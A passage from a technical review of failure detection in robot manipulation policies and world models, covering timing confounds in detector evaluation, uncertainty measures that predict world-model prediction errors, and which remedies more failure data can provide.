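| Wording of the instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Camera image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
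| Policy's internal activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Time of planning (old plan against new) | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, which is too few for the five-step scores to show that the signals are useless. A harder version, with an extra mug in the scene, had 51 failures. Its five-step scores were between 0.51 and 0.60, and only the wording signal was clearly better than chance.

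A fixed early period can't test late warnings, so Li and colleagues also compare only the rollouts still running at a given step, which have all lasted equally long. By about the twelfth planning step, the activation and old-plan signals reached 0.70 to 0.79 in the harder version. Both signals contain some information about failure, but only late in the rollout, and the successes still running by then are unusually slow.

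A simple timer makes a good baseline. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) sets a time limit 20% above the 75th percentile of successful completion times, with a minimum of 100 steps. Its monitor raises an alarm if the robot's motion collapses after that limit. In 400 held-out attempts, it flagged all 208 failures, but also 18% of the successes. A learned detector that only matches these results adds little unless it warns earlier.

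Slowness is sometimes a real sign of trouble. Gu and colleagues found that some failed rollouts looked fine until they ran out of time, so the annotators for *SAFE* marked those failures at the end.

Training can also reduce the influence of time. Liu and colleagues cut off their unlabelled failure recordings two action chunks after the failure begins, which removes long periods of repeated attempts. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains its detector only on the period before a failure begins and counts only alarms raised by then. The detector does 1% worse than SAFE's LSTM version on new tasks but 30% better on new skills. The paper's explanation is that signs from after a failure describe only the failures already in the training data.

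*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on the period after a failure begins. It defines the start of a failure partly by lateness, so an attempt can count as failing if it has not reached the next stage by the time most successful attempts would have. The reported AUROC of 0.991 for π0.5 in simulation may therefore partly reflect how late the robot is.

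Tests should also compare successes and failures from the same task and policy. On LIBERO-Long, a detector could score well just by recognising which tasks usually fail. Calculating AUROC separately for each task and averaging the results shows whether it is doing this.

If failures come from half-trained policies and successes from experts, a detector can learn to recognise clumsy movement. The successes and failures in a test should come from the same version of the policy. If the detector's score falls to chance once the successes and failures are matched for time, task and policy, it was relying on a difference in one of these rather than on signs of failure.

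### States and actions missing from the training data

A world model may also be wrong because its training data contained nothing close to the new situation. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested this with a 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 simulated tasks, from robot manipulation to Atari games. They use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what actually happens.

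They describe three forms of model error. The encoder may misrepresent the scene, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training. The model may ignore the action, as in the action-blind fitting discussed earlier. Or a longer prediction may include an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

Three measurements, none of which needs labels, predict where this will happen. One decodes the predicted latent $\hat z$ into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change:

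$$u_r = \left\|\hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\right\|.$$

Hansen and Wang use three measures to warn that a world model's prediction may be wrong. The first is how much a scene changes when it is encoded and then decoded, which is a lot if the encoder can't represent the scene well. The second is how much the prediction shifts between the later steps of removing noise, and the third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. They divide each measure by the usual amount of motion in the task, because scenes with more motion raise all three.

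On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each measurement had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with prediction quality. The measurements also identified tasks where the model ignored actions (AUROC 0.87 to 0.89) and tasks where its predictions were no better than repeating the last frame (AUROC 0.92 to 0.94). However, the amount of motion alone gave AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.93 on these two tests, so the measurements add little on the second.

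Hansen and Wang continued training the original model on the existing data, but sampled equally from every task so that tasks with long recordings no longer dominated. This improved the quality of predicted video on held-out recordings by 0.88 decibels, which is roughly 18% less squared error.

New data made a much larger difference on ten unfamiliar tasks. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways and retrained the model on each set. The table shows how good the predicted video is relative to repeating the last frame, and the score a planner gets when it uses the model to choose actions. Random actions score 0.118.

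| Added data | Video quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Robot takes no action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for a high $u_r$ | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Choosing actions with a high $u_r$, where the model is likely to be wrong, improved the task score by 0.049 without an expert. Recordings of no action or random actions greatly improved the video but lowered the task score. The planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions, so poor actions in the new data may have lowered the score by giving the search a worse starting point. Each task score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

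Most of the improvement in video quality came from learning what the new scenes look like. After training on random-action data, video quality was −11.29 decibels with a fixed encoder and +2.66 when the encoder was retrained too. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about new failures in a familiar kitchen, where only the consequence of an action is new. On ten tasks from the original training set, retraining the whole model with new data improved video quality by only 0.8 to 1.1 decibels, whatever the data's source. Hansen and Wang also didn't test failure warnings or real robots.

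Poor predictions for unfamiliar successes as well as failures are the sign of missing data, and these measurements are often high too. A confident model can still be wrong, so a small training test is more reliable. The engineer trains the model with a few dozen added recordings of the new situation, then compares the result with that from adding the same number of ordinary recordings, keeping the sensors and horizon the same. CureWM's wrist tilts fit this pattern, since the model improved on them only when its training data included tilts.

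### What more failure data can fix

| Cause | Effect of more failure recordings | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors don't register the difference | None | A sensor that registers it before the failure |
| The prediction ends too early | Can help a value output if the inputs contain an early sign | A longer horizon, with frequent restarts from real images |
| The detector relies on elapsed time or another correlate | Can make it worse if the new failures share the correlate | Slow successes, shortened failures and matched tests |
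| The training data lack similar states and actions | Direct improvement, if the recordings cover the new situation | Varied successful recordings, balanced sampling or a more general encoder |

Collecting failures is usually the most expensive step, so an engineer can start with matching times and restarting predictions, which need only existing recordings. For the weak grip on the cup, a force sensor could give a warning before the lift. A camera-only model might need thousands of recordings to find a sign of the weak grip in the images, if they show one at all.
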